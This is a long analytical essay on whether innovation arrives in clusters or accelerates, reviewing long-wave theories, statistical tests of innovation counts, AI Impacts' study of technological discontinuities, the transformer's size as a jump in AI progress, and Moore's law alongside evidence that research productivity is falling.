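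Breakthroughs also differ greatly in size. The physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues found that film revenues follow a power law, in which a few huge successes outweigh most of the rest. Buchanan's *In search of the black swans* reports similar patterns in the returns on new drugs and university patents. Sornette concludes that judging research over a limited period is very unreliable, because the period will contain only a few major discoveries. These data measure money rather than scientific importance, but they suggest that two or three unusually large successes could be mistaken for an acceleration.

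### Innovations and slumps

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that industrial economies grow in waves of about 50 years, with upswings starting in 1787, 1843 and 1898. In his account, radical innovations start new industries, and growth slows when their effects run out. Simon Kuznets objected in a 1940 review that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations cluster nor explained why they should. In *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), Kleinknecht considers both objections essentially right.

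Schumpeter's theory may not depend on breakthroughs arriving in clusters. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, interprets him as saying that one radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitators and improvers. That doesn't imply that unrelated innovations, such as a new drug and a new engine, arrive together.

In 1975, Gerhard Mensch distinguished inventions from innovations, which are inventions put to practical use. He found that inventions were spread fairly randomly over time, but innovations bunched in depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that firms neglect new inventions while their existing products make money, and take the risk only when profits fall. According to *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973*, he proposed a series of S-curves rather than a strict cycle, with long periods of growth separated by short intervals of turbulence.

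Mensch's list was a weak basis for judging whether innovations cluster. He drew on a 1958 book that dealt more with inventions than innovations, and whose cases were not meant as a representative sample. Kleinknecht accepted that the list missed many innovations from the early years of upswings. He pooled it with two others to get 311 cases and found hardly any sign of waves before the mid-19th century. After that he found two broad waves, each running about 10 to 15 years ahead of the economy.

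Kleinknecht counted an innovation three times if it appeared in all three lists, to give more weight to the cases that experts agreed on. But if every case were counted three times, the variance would be three times the mean even without any real clustering. Kleinknecht says the waves don't depend on the weighting, and he also tested each list separately.

The choice of periods is harder to defend. Kleinknecht dated his periods in advance by shifting the economic waves back 12 years, then compared the average innovation rates between them. The economist Solomos Solomou applied Mensch's dates to one of the same lists and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Silverberg argues that dividing the record in this way may just pick out random stretches of high and low activity. He adds that Kleinknecht's and Solomou's tests were unsuitable for small yearly counts and that such work must also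 allow for the clear upward trend.

### A test without chosen periods

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested for clusters without dividing history into good and bad periods. They merged two lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date when the lists disagreed. This gave a count for every year from 1764 to 1976, ranging from zero to eight (data described in *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses, 2005).

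Their method, Poisson regression, lets the expected count change smoothly over time. In one version, the expected count in year t is

μ(t) = exp(a + b·t + c·t²)

and the actual count varies around it as chance dictates. They compared this with a negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate also varies randomly from year to year, making the variance larger than the mean. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, even when the pure Poisson model had a more flexible trend.

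So the innovations are more clustered than a smooth trend and chance would produce. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that one cluster persists or sets off another. Their 2000 working paper concludes that those who think clusters of innovations drive long economic waves "have stretched the statistical evidence too far". Such clusters could mislead someone extrapolating a trend, but wouldn't help them predict when the trend would change.

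Some of the extra variation may come from how the lists were compiled. Experts chose what counted as a basic innovation, and its date is often debatable. As Kleinknecht acknowledges, a compiler may also search some periods more carefully than others, which would create a cluster where none existed.

De Groot and Franses reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in the same data. They tried 66 possible lengths, kept the five that fitted best, and then tested those five as if they had chosen them in advance. Even so, the 13-year and 34-year cycles weren't statistically significant on their own. The 61-year cycle has the strongest support, but the data cover only three and a half repetitions of it. They also left the extra random variation out of the Poisson model, and this omission tends to make patterns look more certain than they are.

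Their results don't clearly support Mensch either. From 1883 on, innovation peaked when the economy was at its low points, as he would expect. But before 1850, innovation and the economy hit their low points together.

A long upswing in output doesn't show that innovations have clustered. Silverberg describes a model he built with Lehnert in which innovations arrive at random at a constant rate, but firms need new equipment to use them. The simulated economy still fluctuates over periods of 40 to 60 years. Their 1993 paper on the model also reports that innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth at the same date but was an excellent predictor of it 20 to 30 years later.

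### Breakthrough patents

Expert lists contain a few hundred innovations at most. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, instead had a computer compare the wording of millions of US patents going back to 1840. Words that had been rare in earlier patents counted for more. They scored each patent by a ratio:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

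A high score means a patent used language that was new at the time and then became common. For example, an early electrical patent would share little wording with earlier patents and a lot with later ones. Kelly and colleagues classed the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs.

The study found a wave in the 1880s, dominated by electricity and transport, another in the 1920s and 1930s, dominated by chemicals and electricity, and a third after 1980, dominated by computers and communications. This is better evidence of real waves than the expert lists, because nobody had to decide which inventions were famous enough to include. The 1880s and 1930s match Mensch's clusters, but the waves also include the boom of the 1920s, so they don't suggest that slumps cause breakthroughs. Three waves are also too few to establish a regular cycle.

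The measure covers only inventions patented in the United States, and changes in patent law or in how lawyers write patents can affect the scores. It also favours patents at the start of growing fields, since those have many similar successors. The waves may therefore show when new fields opened up, rather than when unrelated breakthroughs coincided.

### How real clusters could form

A new instrument or general method can make many advances possible at once. Soon after astronomers began using telescopes, around 1610, they found mountains on the Moon, moons around Jupiter and the phases of Venus. Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 led Henri Becquerel to look for similar rays from uranium, and he found radioactivity the next year. By the end of 1898 the Curies had used it to find two new elements. Machine tools had a similar effect on 19th-century manufacturing, though more slowly.

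Silverberg prefers this kind of explanation to one based on isolated innovations. He cites the economist Carlota Perez, who wrote of technological systems such as the electrical inventions of the 1870s to 1900, or electronics from valves to integrated circuits. Silverberg and Verspagen found no knock-on effects in their data, but they counted all industries together, so unrelated innovations elsewhere could have hidden a burst in one field. Such a burst should fade as people run out of problems that suit the new method, so progress would follow an S-curve.

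Another possible cause is recombination. Ten known parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190, so the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of parts. The theory of the adjacent possible, associated with the biologist Stuart Kauffman, turns this into a growth law. In a simple version, each combination of i existing items has a probability α^i of producing something new. With M items, the expected number of new ones in each round is

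(1 + α)^M − 1

If α is 0.01, 100 items produce about 1.7 new ones per round, 500 produce 144, and 1,000 produce about 21,000. The same rule produces growth that looks slow for a long time and then speeds up sharply.

Real inventors couldn't keep up with such a formula, because most combinations are worthless and somebody has to find and test the useful ones. Diamond (2026) criticises the theory on different grounds in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, arguing that entrepreneurs make leaps rather than only taking the next available step. Recombination alone also predicts steady acceleration rather than clusters. It produces a cluster only when a new part, such as the transistor, combines usefully with many existing ones.

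The model Silverberg favours also accounts for missing links between technologies. It represents technologies as points in a space, and an invention is useful only if a chain of other workable technologies connects it to what people can already do. Filling one gap can make a group of isolated inventions usable at once, much as Wilkinson's boring machine did for Watt's engine. In simulations, this produces clusters even without economic slumps, and the most radical innovations cluster the most.

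### Simultaneous discovery

If discoveries depend on prerequisites, several people should often make the same discovery soon after the prerequisites are in place. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 apparent examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection, and four observers independently reported sunspots soon after the telescope came into use.

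The list is good evidence that prerequisites matter. It would be a strange coincidence if four people had noticed sunspots within a couple of years for unrelated reasons. But Ogburn and Thomas searched for simultaneous discoveries and didn't count those that only one person made, so we can't tell from their list how common simultaneous discovery is. Some of the cases also look less alike when examined in detail.

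Such cases also don't show that inventions are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared these figures with a game of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, on average about 184 apples will be chosen by two people, 61 by three and 15 by four. These numbers are very close to Merton's. But about 368 apples will be chosen by nobody. In the same way, a discovery that many researchers could make can still go unmade for a while.

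Simultaneous discovery also differs from a cluster of breakthroughs, because two people inventing the telephone produce only one invention. Simultaneous discovery suggests that some prerequisite has recently arrived, but a cluster occurs only if that prerequisite makes many different discoveries possible.

### A "knowledge boom threshold"

In *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount*, Fu, Kang and colleagues (2021) claim to have found a threshold beyond which knowledge in a field grows faster. They analysed more than 185 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 and built a citation network for each of 311 disciplines. They scored the amount of knowledge in each network from its structure. A paper scores highly if many later papers build on it, directly or through other papers, and if it builds on well-recognised work itself.

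The number of papers rose ever faster, but in most disciplines the knowledge score rose by roughly the same amount each year. In 40 disciplines it bent upward, with nothing unusual in the number of papers at the time. Fu and colleagues explain the bend with a model of spreading understanding. A paper becomes "active" once enough related papers are active, and activity spreads through the whole network when

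m > a·log n + 1

Here m is the average number of references per paper, n is the number of papers, and a is how many related papers someone needs in order to understand one.

Fu and colleagues calculate *a* separately for each discipline from *m* and *n*, so the formula can be made to fit wherever the bend occurs. The result would be important if *a* could be measured independently and used to predict booms. Fu and colleagues also define a boom by how badly a straight line fits the score, using a cut-off they chose.

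The values of a are also hard to interpret. The study gives engineering as an example of a field that tends to reach the threshold, and its totals for engineering work out to about 1.3 citations per paper within the discipline. With nearly 12 million papers, a is about 0.02, which would mean that understanding a paper requires a fiftieth of another paper. The low figure more likely reflects which citations the database recorded. The study is therefore very weak evidence for a threshold. The upward bends may be real, but they are in a citation-based score, and changes in citation habits or database coverage could also cause them.

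### Milestones that come ever faster

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) makes the much broader claim that evolution and technology form one accelerating process. As evidence, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, showing how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with billions of years between the earliest milestones and only years or decades between the latest.

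The usual objection is that people list recent events more finely. Someone today may count the telephone, the computer and the internet separately, but treat thousands of years of improvements in stone tools as one milestone. Suppose major advances had in fact happened at a constant rate, and that the chance of an advance making the list was inversely proportional to its age. With about 4.6 listed events for each factor of ten in age, the list would look like this:

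| Time before the present | Listed events | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 4.6 | 1,950 years |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 4.6 | 195 years |
| 10 to 100 years | 4.6 | 20 years |

The gaps between milestones shrink a hundredfold even though progress never accelerated. The way Kurzweil drew the chart adds to the effect, because the gap between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first to the present, so recent gaps have to be short. Almost any list of milestones spread over billions of years will slope the same way when both scales are logarithmic.

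Kurzweil was accused of picking events to suit his case, so he combined 15 lists from other sources, including encyclopaedias and scientists, and found a similar pattern. This deals with his own preferences but not with recency bias. The compilers all lived at about the same time, so they probably shared that bias, and combining their lists wouldn't remove it.

Another problem, which the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, is that the milestones would seem to converge on the present whenever somebody drew the chart. A list compiled in 1900 would have converged on 1900. The hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population doesn't have this problem, because it was based on counts of people rather than on judgments about which events were important.

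Recency bias makes milestone charts nearly useless for measuring how fast progress has accelerated. It doesn't show that progress was steady, though, and the growth of population and output since prehistory is much better evidence that it wasn't. The same bias may affect the lists of basic innovations. In de Groot and Franses's model, the underlying rate of innovation rises by about 1% a year, or roughly ninefold between 1764 and 1976. Some of that rise is probably real, since the number of inventors grew too, but the lists alone can't show how much.

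## A search for sudden jumps in 37 technologies

The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a baseline for guessing whether AI will. It searched measurements, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, for records that arrived far ahead of the earlier trend. It used measurements rather than a list of milestones, which depends on what its compiler thinks is important. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, though the project's own tables list 38.

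### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offered a bounty for examples. They then looked for data on the suggestions, but left about fifty unfinished or unexamined.

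For each new record, they calculated

jump = (new record − last record) / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so this is a 95-year jump. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings instead of units.

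AI Impacts counted anything above ten years as a jump and anything above a hundred as a large one. Sparse or erratic data often stray from any trend line, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The project calls the jumps that met this test "robust", and "clear" means the same thing below.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a good example. Physicists have been looking for ones that work at higher temperatures since 1911. The table gives some of the records in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), with jump sizes from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

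| Year | Warmest known superconductor (K) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 4.2 | – |
| 1930 | 9.3 | – |
| 1941 | 16 | 14 |
| 1973 | 23 | under 10 |
| 1986 | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | 105 | 10 |

Between 1911 and 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 30.8 K, or 0.41 K a year. A ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper then raised it by 58 K within a year. That increase would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate, so it put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

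But the estimate of more than a century assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line. If it was exponential, with the record growing by about 2.9% a year, the same discovery is a 34-year jump. A straight line through only the 1973 and 1986 records gives about 60 years. The discovery is a jump on all three trends.

The choice of trend matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If warship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But Grace noticed that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

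The warship record also has no jumps when compared with a hyperbolic trend, although AI Impacts had counted eleven in tonnage alone. The project normally expected progress to follow a straight line or an exponential, so smooth hyperbolic growth could appear in its results as a series of jumps. Some of the jumps it counted may therefore have been part of smooth growth.

### The ten largest clear jumps

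Ten events each produced a clear jump of more than a century on at least one measure.

| Year | Event | Measure, before and after | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure, 13 to 62.5 m | 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship displacement, 6,100 to 32,200 tons | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message, 14 to 455 knots | 2,085 |
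| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | The same, 455 to 35,400 knots | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached, 17 to 42 km | 227 |
| 1919 | Non-stop transatlantic flight | Crossing speed, 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span, 1,850 to 3,500 feet | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight (TNT = 1), 1.85 to 4,500 | 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic, 288 to 10,000 knots | 500 |
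| 1987 | Yttrium ceramic | Superconducting temperature, 35 to 93 K | 140 |

The size of the nuclear jump also depends on which trend is fitted to the earlier explosives data, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still finds a jump equal to more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate with its other fits.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found no jump of even ten years' progress in 18 of the 38 trends, and no clear jump of more than a century's progress in 26. Particle accelerators improved fairly smoothly, as did the capacity of communication cables. A technology's fame did not reliably predict a jump. Penicillin, for example, caused none in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

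Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic. As with the 1919 flight, a technology's speed counts in these cases only once it has enough range to make the crossing. Missiles are an extreme case because they coast for most of their flight, so their range depends on their speed. Grace calculates that a missile needs to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean this way, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Someone could have predicted this jump from the steady improvement of rockets, but not from the record for crossing speeds.

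Nuclear weapons and the yttrium ceramic depended on recent discoveries in basic science. In other cases, somebody wanted an extreme result and accepted a poor product to get it. Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, which fired small shells and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and its owners ran it at a loss for years.

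Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, neither large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a plausible explanation, which is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

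### What happened after the jumps

A jump leads to a takeoff only if progress stays faster afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a jump, so at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps also changed pace. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

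The method itself produces some of this association. When a trend speeds up, AI Impacts keeps comparing new records with the old rate until two in a row are ahead of what that rate predicts. The first few points of a lasting acceleration will therefore often register as a jump. Forecasters can still treat a jump as a possible sign of faster growth, but the association doesn't show that jumps cause faster growth.

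The power of the best explosive did take off, rising from 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960 (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly through lasers. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

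In other cases, progress stopped for decades or longer. Five Egyptian pyramids raised the height record from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for forty years.

The record temperature for superconductivity rose faster for a time, then slowed. AI Impacts reports that progress went from 0.41 K a year before the jump to 5.7 K a year after it. But the second figure appears to include a 2015 record of about 200 K for a hydrogen-sulphur compound that superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose from 35 K in 1986 to 133 K in 1993, or 14 K a year. *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching*, a conference abstract, notes that significant advances since 1993 had come only under high pressure.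 Dumé (2026) reports in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* that the same team has since reached 151 K at ordinary pressure.

Progress since 1993 therefore averages about 0.5 K a year, close to the rate before the jump. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1986–1993 trend would have expected a room-temperature superconductor by about 2005. The fast period lasted about seven years, so it looks like a new S-curve rather than a lasting takeoff.

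### Limits of the search

AI Impacts looked for striking examples, so its trends jump more often than ordinary ones. It found a clear jump of more than a century's progress in 32% of them, which it treats as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this selected group, such jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of each trend, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress.

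Most of the jumps came after 1800, but that may be because the data are better for that period. Two obscure 18th-century cotton gins look like jumps of over a thousand years each, probably because nobody recorded the machines in between.

A jump can also disappear when the measure changes. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A ship took about nine days, so it was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The nuclear jump seems to disappear when measured by explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, explosive power equal to a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 using TNT in 1920 and about $16,800 using an additional atomic bomb in 1946. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000.

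These measures matter to different people. An air force carrying a bomb across an ocean cares about its weight, while a mining company cares about cost. Similarly, a jump in an AI system's test score may or may not affect what people can do with the system.

### Applying the yardstick to AI

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no ten-year jump in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well at labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

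The transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in current language models, is a stronger candidate. The forum essay *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* estimates that the transformer was worth 9 to 15 months of AI progress.

The essay starts from an Epoch AI estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 10 to 50. If efficiency triples every year, a gain of that size would take 2.1 to 3.6 years. But better algorithms have supplied only about a third of progress in language models, and the rest came from more computing and data. Dividing by three gives roughly 9 to 15 months of progress from all sources. The essay applies the threefold rate to progress as a whole, but its answer follows only if the rate is for algorithms alone. The essay's author is sceptical of the result and guesses that AI would be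 more than a year behind without transformers.

The underlying research is also less precise than this range suggests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 test results from language models and estimated the transformer's gain at 3 to 46 times. It also found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved every 8 or 9 months since 2012. Epoch AI's summary equates the transformer with almost two years of algorithmic progress, which is about eight months of total progress if algorithms account for a third of the total.

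Later work makes the transformer look more important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these tests, they estimate a gain of about 77 times at the amounts of computing used in 2017 and 352 times at those used in 2023. By the essay's method, these gains are worth about 16 and 21 months.

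Their results also cast doubt on the average rate used to measure the jump, because that rate includes the transformer, which accounts for much of the measured improvement. In their reconstruction, all the other innovations together made training only about 9.5 times more efficient. If that took roughly six years, efficiency grew about 45% a year. At that rate, the 77-fold gain of 2017 equals almost twelve years of algorithmic progress, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But computing budgets were also growing about fourfold a year. Counting both sources of progress, the jump shrinks to about two and a half years.

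All of this depends on extrapolation, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial models have. The yearly rates are also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three widely quoted estimates agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things.

The transformer's gain didn't arrive all at once either. According to the forum essay, two years passed between the first paper and large transformers such as GPT-2. The essay's guess is that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, was worth at least five years of progress in its field and perhaps decades. If that's right, the larger jump was in a narrow ability, though two examples can't establish a pattern.

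If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer also changed the rate of progress. Its advantage over the older design grew from 77-fold to 352-fold in six years, which added almost 30% a year to efficiency without further invention. But this extra growth came from larger computing budgets, so it would stop if those budgets stopped growing.

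## Computer chips and the rising cost of discovery

AI developers could keep increasing their computing budgets partly because chips kept improving. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its calculations) doubles about every two years. Unlike steam engines and aircraft, chips were used for decades to help design their successors, yet transistor counts continued to grow exponentially and never hyperbolically.

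### Designing chips with chips

Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, by hand. Released in 1971, it had about 2,300 transistors. Nobody could draw billions of them, so designers handed more and more of the work to software. Engineers now use something like a programming language to describe what a circuit should do. One program turns the description into a network of standard components, another places the components and routes the wires, and others simulate the result to find errors.

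Software also helps with manufacturing. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and the features on advanced chips are so small that the light blurs them. Programs calculate how to distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out right. All of this software runs on computers made from earlier chips.

In Solomonoff's toy model, where computers do all the work of making faster computers, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. But the number of transistors on real chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. One reason the doublings didn't speed up is that a chip with twice as many transistors has at least twice as many parts to place and check, so a computer that is twice as fast finishes the next design no sooner.

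Besides better designs, manufacturers need finer printing machines, purer chemicals and new factories, and they have to learn to make each new kind of chip without too many defects. Faster computers help with some of this, but a factory still takes years to build. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a summary of a sceptical argument about self-improving AI, adds that fitting more transistors into the same space is expensive, physically difficult and energy-intensive.

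### What Moore's law cost

The number of people working on chips also had to grow. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define

research productivity = percentage growth rate of A / number of researchers

For chips, A is the number of transistors on a chip. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of college graduates, or how many researchers the money could have hired. The data, described in a 2017 working-paper version, cover 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. If research productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in research effort would have made growth 18 times faster, and transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. They were still doubling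 every two years, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give falls between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Bloom and colleagues also assume that chip density grew at a constant rate. If Moore's law slowed in the later years, research productivity fell further than they estimate.

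These figures imply that φ, the exponent in the idea production function that captures how existing technology affects the search for more, is about 0.8 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace of discovery. Transistor counts grew 35% a year (with continuous compounding) while research productivity fell about 7% a year. Under that assumption, 1 − φ is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore made a given research team's next absolute gain about 74% larger. The gain would have had to double to keep the team's percentage growth rate constant, so that rate fell by about 13% with each doubling.

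If φ were 0.8 and the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014. They actually rose about three-millionfold.

The returns to research, r, come out at about 5, because transistor counts doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. That is far above 1, the threshold for self-feeding acceleration. If chips had done all the research themselves, so that doubling the transistors doubled the workforce, p in the growth law would have been about 1.8. Starting with a doubling time of two years, the formula would have reached infinity in under five years. (The 1.8 is somewhat too high, because φ already includes the help that design software gave.)

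But the workforce consisted of people, and it grew much more slowly than the technology improved. Better chips attracted more research money because they were useful throughout the economy, but research effort doubled only once for every five doublings of the transistor count. That increase adds about 0.2 to p, bringing it to 1, which is exponential growth. The match is partly circular, because the estimate of φ already assumes steady growth. It may also reflect planning. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target, so companies may have spent roughly what they needed to stay on schedule.

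An r of 5 also depends on measuring progress by transistor count. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the tenth root of its transistor count, r would be about 0.5 over the same period. The *Summary* cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues that found exponential improvements in hardware producing only linear gains in performance. Applying the chip figures to another technology first requires deciding which of these measures matters.

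### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for other fields. The table uses the figures in their 2017 version, with φ calculated as before.

| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −6.2 |
| Wheat, seed research, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −5.8 |
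| Cotton, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (rose 1.7-fold) | 1.9 |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 |

(For drugs, they counted approvals instead of a growth rate, so the data don't give a value for φ.)

When φ is negative, even the absolute gains shrink. At φ = −2.4, each doubling of the economy's productivity cuts the next gain from a given research effort to about a fifth of its former size. The corresponding r is about 0.3. Kremer's population loop needed an r of about one-third, and AI software on fixed hardware needs an r of 1.

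Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though a φ of 0.8 means that each advance in chips made the next one harder to find by a much smaller amount. Productivity fell faster because companies put so much research into chips that they moved through the available improvements faster than anyone else did.

Research productivity doesn't always decline steadily. In cancer research, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s. Between 1985 and 2006, however, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight to just over one. A forecaster with only the first decade of data might have concluded that cancer research was taking off.

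Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy as well as in individual fields. Data on a single field can't show whether new technologies make up for diminishing returns in older ones, as people move from steam to electricity to chips. The economy-wide decline shows that they haven't fully done so.

Economists disagree about what the decline means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips, because transistors added per researcher rose well over 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. By that measure, chip research became far more productive.

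Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that slow growth is only indirect evidence about how hard ideas are to find. They matched patents to nearly all US firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among the publicly traded firms that earlier work relied on. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% early in the period and 4.8% later. The link between a firm's patents and its growth held steady, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined. They suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas.

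*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, also finds that research has become more productive for the firms that pay for it. It concludes that the results of that research go out of date sooner because rivalry between firms has increased. Firms could then get good returns from research while the economy gains little, if much of the research only leads to one firm's product replacing another's.

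Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but their evidence weakens the case for a φ as low as −2.4. It weakens the figure for chips much less, because Bloom and colleagues measured that technology directly rather than inferring it from economic growth.

### More papers, flat progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar gap in science as a whole. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and the number of researchers grew even faster. Research spending in the seven largest funding countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Yet by the measures they collect, progress has been constant or slowing.

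One of these measures is the variety of phrases in paper titles, which grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated. Another is the age of the work that wins Nobel Prizes. In 1970, about 90% of the papers behind that year's prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. That could mean major discoveries have become rarer, but the number of prizes is limited, so a growing backlog of good work would also make winners wait longer.

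Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists rated recent discoveries about as important as older ones, even though research had grown enormously. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will cause an intelligence explosion, uses this survey to argue that science turns exponentially growing resources into linear progress. He points out that science already improves itself, since it produced computers and the internet, which help scientists work faster. He argues that scientific progress hasn't exploded because speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

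The history of chip design fits his point about bottlenecks, but the survey is weak evidence for linear progress. The Nobel committees give one prize per field each year, however many major discoveries there are, so the survey can show whether the best work has become more important but not whether the number of important discoveries has increased.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cites the steady rise in chess programs' Elo ratings as another case of exponential inputs producing linear progress. But as in Ord's chess example, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

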